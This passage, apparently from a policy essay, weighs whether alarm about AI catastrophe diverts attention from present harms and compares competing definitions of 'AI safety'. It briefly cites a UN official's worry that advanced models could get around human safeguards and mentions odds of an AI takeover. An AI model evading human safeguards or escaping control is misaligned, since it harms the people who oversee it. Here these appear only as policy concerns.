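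These polls can't isolate the effect of the warnings, because people were also reading about layoffs and using better chatbots. Their headline results also leave out discrimination, the harm many critics most fear people will forget. A pollster could test whether worry about extinction crowds out worry about discrimination by looking at liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly moved (45% and 44%). If such crowding out occurred, liberals' concern about biased AI should have fallen relative to conservatives' over the same years.

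### What researchers study

The second claim is that talk of catastrophe draws researchers away from present harms. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* provides the most detailed evidence on how the safety and ethics fields are related. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics. The two fields were almost the same size, with 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, and only 609 papers covered both.

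Roytburg and Miller then examined who had written papers with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. If specialists had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, the figure would have been about half.

Their other well-known number is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper's abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections between the fields to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people provide many of the connections in almost any co-author network, so this concentration has little to do with the split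 between the fields.

A better measure of the split is the share of researcher pairs, one from each field, who are connected by five or fewer co-authorship links. That share was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled, so the fields are separate, but the gap is not enormous.

None of this shows that one field has taken anything from the other. Heart surgeons and dermatologists also rarely write papers together, and that isn't evidence that heart surgery draws attention from skin disease. Suppose a university has 100 people studying AI ethics and 50 studying AI safety, and five years later it has 130 and 150. If all the new safety researchers came from physics, ethics lost nobody to safety, but if 40 of them would otherwise have joined the ethics group, it lost 40 people even though it grew. The two groups might write together equally rarely in either case, and both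 cases are compatible with Silva and Oduro's finding that ethics papers nearly quadrupled while safety papers grew faster.

The separation between the co-authorship networks of AI ethics and AI safety may even be slight evidence against one kind of displacement, in which researchers leave ethics for safety. A researcher who switched would have co-authors in both fields, so her publications would link them. If hundreds of people had switched, the fields ought to look more connected than they do. This reasoning doesn't apply to students who chose safety from the start, who are probably the larger group.

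### What funding data would add

Roytburg and Miller describe the distraction argument but decline to judge it, and they have no data on funding, which is a large part of the complaint. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report that people in AI ethics think concern about catastrophe draws money and talent away from social harms, and that some people in AI safety deny there is an imbalance.

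Records from individual donors would help settle whether concern about catastrophe draws money from work on present harms. Suppose a foundation gave $10 million for work on discrimination last year, and this year gives $6 million for that and $8 million for work on loss of control. It has probably moved $4 million to loss of control. If a new donor supplies the $8 million and the foundation keeps giving $10 million, funding for work on discrimination has not fallen. Rejected applications would also help, because they would show which projects a donor turned down when its interests changed.

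The available totals don't suggest that funding for work on present harms has disappeared. Ten foundations pledged $500 million for work on AI and society in October 2025, more than two years after the first wave of extinction warnings. Much of the money for preventing catastrophe came from donors already interested in humanity's long-term future, who might otherwise have spent it on pandemics.

Concern about catastrophe is more likely to draw resources from work on present harms when both are funded inside one company, where a single executive may control both budgets. Lazar and Nelson pointed out cuts to trust and safety teams, which may be an example. But technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff at the time, so they might have made these cuts anyway.

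The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, in November 2022 offers a partial test of whether work on catastrophic risk and work on present harms compete for staff. Catastrophic risk work lost a large source of money for reasons unrelated to AI. If the two causes compete, organisations working on present harms should then have found it easier to hire. But OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, which changed the job market for everybody in the field, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate.

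### What governments act on

The claim about governments matters most, and there seems to be no adequate study of it. Such a study would classify several years of hearings, bills, budgets and staff by the harm they dealt with. It would also need to show what attention to catastrophe replaced, since a committee's hearings on loss of control might have replaced hearings on biased hiring or on something unrelated to AI, such as farm subsidies.

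It is at least plausible that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms, because a committee has a fixed number of days and a minister can get only so many bills through a legislature. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords committee's view that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, although the committee couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

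The evidence from individual cases is mixed. The Bletchley summit concentrated on catastrophe, but President Biden's executive order, signed the same week, also covered workers and civil rights. New York and California have passed laws on both companion chatbots and catastrophic risk.

The period when governments lost interest in catastrophe is more informative. If loss of control and discrimination compete for a fixed amount of official attention, discrimination should have gained attention then. In June 2025, the American institute's new task list left out both loss of control and individual rights. The declaration from the New Delhi summit mentioned neither safety nor discrimination. These cases suggest that attention to both concerns depends more on a government's general enthusiasm for regulating AI than on competition between them. Two cases can't prove this, and Britain's institute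 dropped bias while continuing to work on loss of control.

Bargaining over legislation could harm people even if concern about catastrophe distracts nobody. The draft Great American AI Act combined federal rules on catastrophic risk with limits on state AI laws. A legislator who cares about both catastrophic risk and biased models might accept weaker state protection against bias in exchange for the federal rules. Counting hearings would not reveal this trade, because it would happen in negotiations over a single bill.

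The public doesn't seem to want the government to neglect present harms in order to prevent catastrophe. About as many people want it to protect workers as want it to keep AI under human control, so a legislature that deals only with catastrophe can't easily justify that choice by citing public opinion.

### Whether alarm spreads to other harms

Alarm about catastrophe may also help people who work on present harms. Someone who hears that AI companies can't control their agents may begin to doubt the companies' hiring software too. In Hoes and Gilardi's first study, people who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms. The effect was smaller in the third study and no longer significant, so the evidence for this idea is about as shaky as the evidence for distraction.

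In a Quinnipiac poll taken after the September warnings, 86% of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Civil rights groups might be able to use this support, but "safety standards" could mean tests for biological weapons, tests for discrimination or both, and whoever writes the standards will decide which of these they require.

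Part of the disagreement may be about whether a loss means less money or a smaller share of it. Suppose alarm about catastrophe leads a government to raise its AI budget from $100 million to $200 million, and the part for present harms goes from $60 million to $80 million. People working on those harms have a third more money, but their share has fallen from 60% to 40%. They can truthfully complain of being pushed aside, even though the other side is right that funding for both has grown.

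To find out which effect is stronger, researchers need something that raises alarm about catastrophe without changing AI itself. They could offer 100 randomly chosen legislators a briefing on loss of control, offer another 100 a briefing on an unrelated subject, and count how many bills on AI discrimination each group supported over the next year. If the second group supported 30 and the first only 15, that would be evidence that alarm about catastrophe distracts from present harms. If the first group supported 45, the alarm would seem to have increased concern about present harms too. The researchers would also need to read the bills, in case legislators had accepted weaker civil rights protections in exchange for rules on catastrophe.

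Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the diversion was a mistake. Someone who accepts Christiano's odds of a takeover would give up several hearings on hiring software to reduce those odds, while someone who thinks a takeover is almost impossible would consider one lost hearing a waste. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the dispute over resources to this disagreement about how likely AI is to escape control. They also report the opposite complaint from people in AI safety, who worry that working only on present harms may be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

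## Whether to broaden the term, keep it narrow or replace it

People who disagree about the odds of an AI takeover could still agree on what "AI safety" should mean. Some want the term to cover every harm from AI. Others want to keep it narrow and pursue other aims under different names. A third option is to leave the term vague so that groups with different worries can keep working together, and a fourth is to replace it with words such as rights, accountability and justice. An automated benefits system that makes accurate decisions but never explains them is a hard case for all four proposals.

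### One field for every harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the most detailed argument for a broad meaning of the term. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception. It includes work on bias, surveillance and economic harm as well as on terrorism and runaway agents.

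Many researchers would say they already accept this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think few of them apply it. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, defined the field as preventing "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" and then added that the field was particularly concerned with existential risks. A field's boundaries matter because they influence what its researchers read, who gets funding and which experts politicians consult.

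The Safety Conception has two rivals in their paper. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception admits only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as listing hazards and estimating how likely each one is. To choose between them, Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what we need the concept for, an approach that philosophers call conceptual engineering. They set two tests:

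- The concept should explain what the field's typical research projects have in common.
- Using the concept should help to reduce harm from AI.

On the test of explanation, they argue that the Catastrophic Conception separates work that belongs together. Most technical safety research uses existing models, and its methods don't depend on how large the harm is. A chatbot can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained both. The Engineering Conception leaves out other work in the field, such as philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power.

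This argument works better against the Engineering Conception. Cancer specialists and heart specialists use the same scanners but have good reasons to belong to separate fields. A field devoted to catastrophic risk could likewise borrow its methods from the rest of machine learning and remain separate.

To apply the test of harm reduction, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm it expects each to prevent. The second counts only catastrophic harm, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The second and third have to pass over some good projects, so the first should prevent the most harm.

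They also worry about gatekeeping. Two teams could run the same experiments on an existing model, but under the Catastrophic Conception only a team that connected its results to future systems would be doing safety research. In practice, that would mostly be people who already worried about catastrophe.

The comparison assumes that people can tell how much harm a project will prevent. If they can, the unrestricted community does better almost by definition. But funders often have to guess, especially when they compare a study of mortgage software with a study of pathogens. Two specialist panels with separate budgets might choose better projects, even though neither would consider every harm.

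Someone who fears catastrophe may object that a broader field would neglect it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work. They suspect that it wouldn't prevent more. But a funder who accepts Christiano's odds of a takeover could easily spend as much on loss of control under the broad definition as under the narrow one. Under the broad definition, that funder would have to compare loss of control with other harms, but might not move any money to work on mortgage software.

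They advise AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, conferences to accept both kinds of research, and funders not to require applicants to mention catastrophe. The advice to funders looks the easiest to follow, and it deals directly with the gatekeeping.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of published research. They searched two databases, up to November 2023, for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They narrowed the resulting 2,783 papers to 383 and sorted these into eight categories by the kind of risk each one addressed. The most common category was noise and outliers, as when a program learns from wrongly labelled examples. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes theoretical papers about superintelligent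 AI.

They conclude that the field is much broader than its reputation suggests. They think presenting it as a project about existential risk may keep out researchers who don't share that worry, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the predictions against safety measures in general. The last concern looks weaker now, at least in the United States, where most people still supported safety standards after the September warnings.

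The breadth that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found is mostly technical. "Robust" is a common word in papers about noisy data, so their search was likely to find many of them. They also excluded papers about a single application unless these offered wider lessons, which could rule out a study of one benefits system. Their review is good evidence that safety research in 2023 was not mainly about extinction, but it doesn't show that the field had much to offer a rejected tenant or a content moderator.

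### A narrow term and concept creep

People who would rather keep the term narrow can draw on Fearnley and Habli, who take no side themselves. They borrow the idea of concept creep, which the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 to describe how words for harm gradually widen. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. Vertical creep then extended the word to milder cases, such as single or unintended acts, while horizontal creep extended it to different kinds of case, such as adults who shun a colleague at work.

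Fearnley and Habli compare current uses of "AI safety" with the engineering definition, which covers harm to health, property and the environment. They find that the term now covers milder harms, which they call vertical creep. For example, some research studies chatbots that leave users anxious or dependent, while engineers traditionally counted only severe psychological injury. They also find horizontal creep, in which the term expands to new kinds of harm such as discrimination and threats to democracy.

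They also count existential risk as horizontal creep, because it includes people losing the power to shape their own future as well as deaths. This is a problem for anyone who wants to restrict "safety" to catastrophe and call that its original meaning. Extinction fits the old definition because it is harm to health on the largest possible scale, but the loss of self-determination is new. Christiano thinks even survivors of a takeover would suffer that loss.

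The gradual broadening of "safety" has some benefits. Engineers who consider more kinds of harm may notice how those harms interact, for example when an assistant designed to keep people talking is used mostly by lonely people. Developers also face more pressure under a broader meaning to specify which harms their safety cases cover, and for whom they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

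The drawbacks of a broad term include the overload that Albergotti complained about and quarrels between factions over whose work counts. A broad term can also make it unclear who is responsible for a problem. If nobody can say whether fairness is the job of safety engineers or an ethics team, each group may leave it to the other.

A narrow term avoids some of this confusion. A developer that reports "resistance to weapons misuse" and "fairness to users" separately can't use a rise in one to hide a fall in the other. But naming the two goals separately doesn't guarantee that each will have its own budget.

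Fearnley and Habli recommend that researchers and policymakers state which conception of safety they are using. Doing so would take almost no effort, and it would have made the Bletchley Declaration much easier to interpret.

### Leaving the word vague

Some vagueness can be useful. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer developed the idea of a boundary object in a 1989 study of a natural history museum in California. Professional scientists, amateur collectors and trappers worked with the same specimens for different purposes. Wang thinks "AI safety" lets governments, companies and researchers cooperate in a similar way.

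The comparison also shows that two governments signing a declaration on safe AI have only the word in common. A trapper and a zoologist could disagree about why a dead squirrel mattered, but they could both see the squirrel.

A vague term can hide a conflict between groups that cooperate. Wang's example is the American restriction on exporting advanced chips to China. People who want the United States to win a technological race can support it, and so can people who want fewer organisations to be capable of building dangerous models. If both groups call it a safety measure, neither has to ask whether worse relations with China might make a catastrophe more likely.

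Wang calls safety a boundary object to reopen the argument about what this ambiguous term means, and he wants people to ask whose safety a policy protects.

### Rights, accountability and justice

Domino and Weedon would rather start from people's rights than from the properties of models. They argue that corporate terms such as "mitigations" and "safeguards" draw attention to technical fixes and the company's own exposure. How people classify risks can also limit the remedies they consider. Classifying risks by faults in the system suggests technical repairs, while classifying them by cause may point to someone else in the supply chain, such as the business that chose to use the system.

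Johnson (2023) makes a related complaint in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*. He compares the usual approach to whac-a-mole because harms keep reappearing, and he wants people to change the systems that produce them.

The language of rights can cover most of the harms that critics say safety leaves out. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* lists discrimination, invasion of privacy, lost jobs, misuse of Māori data and lack of access to a remedy. Rights language can also cover catastrophe. In an open letter on 14 September 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called companies' voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" to deal with existing harms or stop advanced models from getting around human safeguards, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).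 Three weeks later, the UN Human Rights Council adopted, without a vote, its first resolution on AI and human rights, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*.

But somebody still has to decide what a replacement term means. Companies increasingly use AI to look for human rights risks among their suppliers, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Accountability by Algorithm* (2026) points out that these tools are not neutral. Whoever designs one has to choose what counts as a warning sign. A company could define "human rights risk" as narrowly as it now defines "safety".

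Rights also don't determine how much risk is too much. Everyone on an aircraft has a right to life, but that doesn't settle whether a dangerous failure may happen once in a million flight-hours or once in a billion. If aviation law replaced "safety" with "rights", regulators would still need to set a numerical limit, and they would probably call it a safety standard.

### An accurate benefits system that gives no reasons

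In an invented example, an agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a year. Its staff get 5,000 of them wrong, and appeals correct 3,000 of those, so 2,000 people end up with the wrong decision. The agency then buys a program that gets only 1,000 wrong. The program gives no reasons for its decisions, and the agency abolishes appeals to save money.

The new system leaves half as many people with the wrong decision, so by that measure it is safer. Appeals would still help. If they corrected the same proportion of mistakes as before, they would leave only 400 people with the wrong decision. But this argument for appeals weakens as the program improves and disappears if the program never makes a mistake.

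Many people would still object to a perfect program that told claimants nothing but yes or no. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) offers a way to explain why, using the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between harming people, which means setting back their interests, and wronging them, which means treating them unjustly. Injuring an attacker in self-defence may harm him without wronging him, while secretly reading a friend's diary wrongs her even if her life goes on as before.

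The program might correctly refuse a woman because her savings are above the limit. If nobody tells her the reason, she may not know to apply again once her savings fall, and losing that money is an ordinary harm. If her savings will never fall and she wouldn't have appealed anyway, she isn't harmed in that way, but the agency has still made an important decision about her life without treating her as someone who deserved an answer.

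Philosophers disagree about whether this wrongs her. Behrends, Basl and Grant, in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues instead that the explanations people want may be impossible to get from an automated system, and recommends judging such systems by their outcomes.

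That objection is stronger for some decisions than for others. It may be impossible to explain why a neural network gave someone a high fraud risk score. But entitlement to a benefit usually follows from written rules, so the agency can cite the savings limit and the woman's bank balance regardless of how the program reached its answer. An appeal requires even less, because another official can decide the claim again without knowing how the program works.

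Even people who care only about outcomes have a reason to want appeals. An agency that hears none will discover few of its mistakes, and it may believe that its program is right 99% of the time because nobody can tell it otherwise.

Adding a human reviewer isn't necessarily enough. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, says that the "mere presence" of a person in the process does not amount to meaningful involvement. Tom Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, develops the point in *Human rights in the loop* (2026). He proposes three tests of human review: controllability, authority and contestability. He stresses that the reviewer needs permission to overrule the system and enough time to do it. An official who has to approve 300 decisions in a seven-and-a-half-hour day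 has 90 seconds for each.

European law already treats accuracy and fair procedure as separate requirements. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* puts accuracy and non-discrimination under substantive fairness, and transparency, human oversight and explanation under procedural fairness. The agency's program might do well on substantive fairness and fail almost completely on procedural fairness.

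### What the case means for each proposal

Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions about power and legitimacy "are not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction". They add that transparency may be valuable in itself, and that accountability is mainly about justice for people whom AI has already harmed. They concede this to show that their definition of AI safety is not so broad as to be trivial, but it means the definition would leave out part of what many critics want.

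| Proposal | Claimants wrongly refused | Claimants correctly refused without reasons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broaden the term to all harms | Covered | Covered only if the silence harms them | Covered |
| Keep it to catastrophe | Left to other laws | Left to other laws | Covered |
| Leave it vague | Depends on who applies it | Depends on who applies it | Depends on who applies it |
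| Replace it with rights | Covered | Covered, if they have a right to reasons | Covered, but no court could put it right afterwards |

Supporters of the broad term could reply that everyone has an interest in respectful treatment, so the silence does harm the woman. Diberardino and colleagues note that some scholars already speak of "dignitary harms". But in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's description, safety researchers take for granted that an outcome is harmful and that they can measure it. Unlike wrong decisions, failures of respect are hard for testers to count, and people disagree about what qualifies as one.

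Calling a wrong a harm may also understate what the agency owes. Diberardino and colleagues argue that wronging people usually creates stronger obligations than harming them. A hospital that gives a patient the correct dose of radiation harms her healthy tissue but doesn't owe her an apology. An agency that had a duty to give the woman reasons still owes her those reasons, even if she can't show that she lost anything.

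The narrow proposal works better in this case than its critics might expect. Where benefits law guarantees reasons and an appeal, the woman doesn't need her problem to be called a safety problem, but the narrow term doesn't help her in a country without such a law.

Leaving the word vague seems the worst choice for her. The agency could truthfully advertise a program as "safe" because it was accurate, and claimants might reasonably assume that "safe" also meant they could object.

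These proposals can also be combined. The agency could test the program for harmful mistakes under a safety law and give claimants reasons and appeals under a law on rights. One practical advantage is that better test results would then never be an excuse for abolishing appeals.

### Who should decide

Starr wanted experts to measure risk and the public to decide how much of it to accept. Deciding what "safety" covers is closer to the public's role, but experts have done much of the deciding so far.

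Expert bodies can draw together evidence that no legislator has time to read, but they hear mostly from organisations that can afford to take part. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) credits 19 reviewers from civil society, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Society, and 14 from industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Neither list includes a trade union. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that AI risk management, if it continues this way, will suit large technology companies and their technical experts but fail to reduce harm enough.

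Legislatures have authority that experts lack. According to ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first*, the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each House, invited written evidence from the public between 25 July and 5 September 2025 and planned to hear witnesses in 2026. In September 2026 it called for a new AI law covering the whole supply chain, a single regulator with enforcement powers, and redress when something goes wrong. The chair, Alex Sobel, wanted people to know when AI is used in decisions that affect them (UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026)).

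Those proposals would help the woman in the example a lot. But six weeks in summer is a short time to submit written evidence, and professional campaigners such as ECNL are far more likely to manage it than somebody living on benefits. The committee also can't make law by itself, and the prime minister has since put international principles ahead of a British AI bill.

One attempt to set priorities in a more participatory way took place in San Francisco in November 2024. François and colleagues describe how Mozilla and Columbia University brought together people from companies, universities, civil society and government. A group of 12 had spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background paper. The meeting produced five priorities for research:

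- ways for more people to contribute to decisions about safety
- content filters that will keep working as AI changes
- shared safety tools for the whole field
- stronger safeguards for AI agents
- longer lists of harms

These informed the French government's plans for the Paris summit in February 2025. The process was more open than a company's internal meeting, but the participants were still experts and practitioners, and they set research priorities rather than a limit on acceptable risk. Members of the public do not seem to have set such a limit for AI yet.

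A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen at random, could do that job. Random selection represents the public well but can miss the people a particular system affects. If 2% of adults claim a benefit, an assembly of 100 will include two claimants on average and has a 13% chance of including none. An assembly on benefits software should therefore reserve some seats for claimants, or let them choose their own representatives.

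Reserved seats wouldn't solve the problem for loss of control, which would affect everyone. An assembly in California could represent Californians perfectly and still accept a risk on behalf of people in Kenya, who had no say in the decision.
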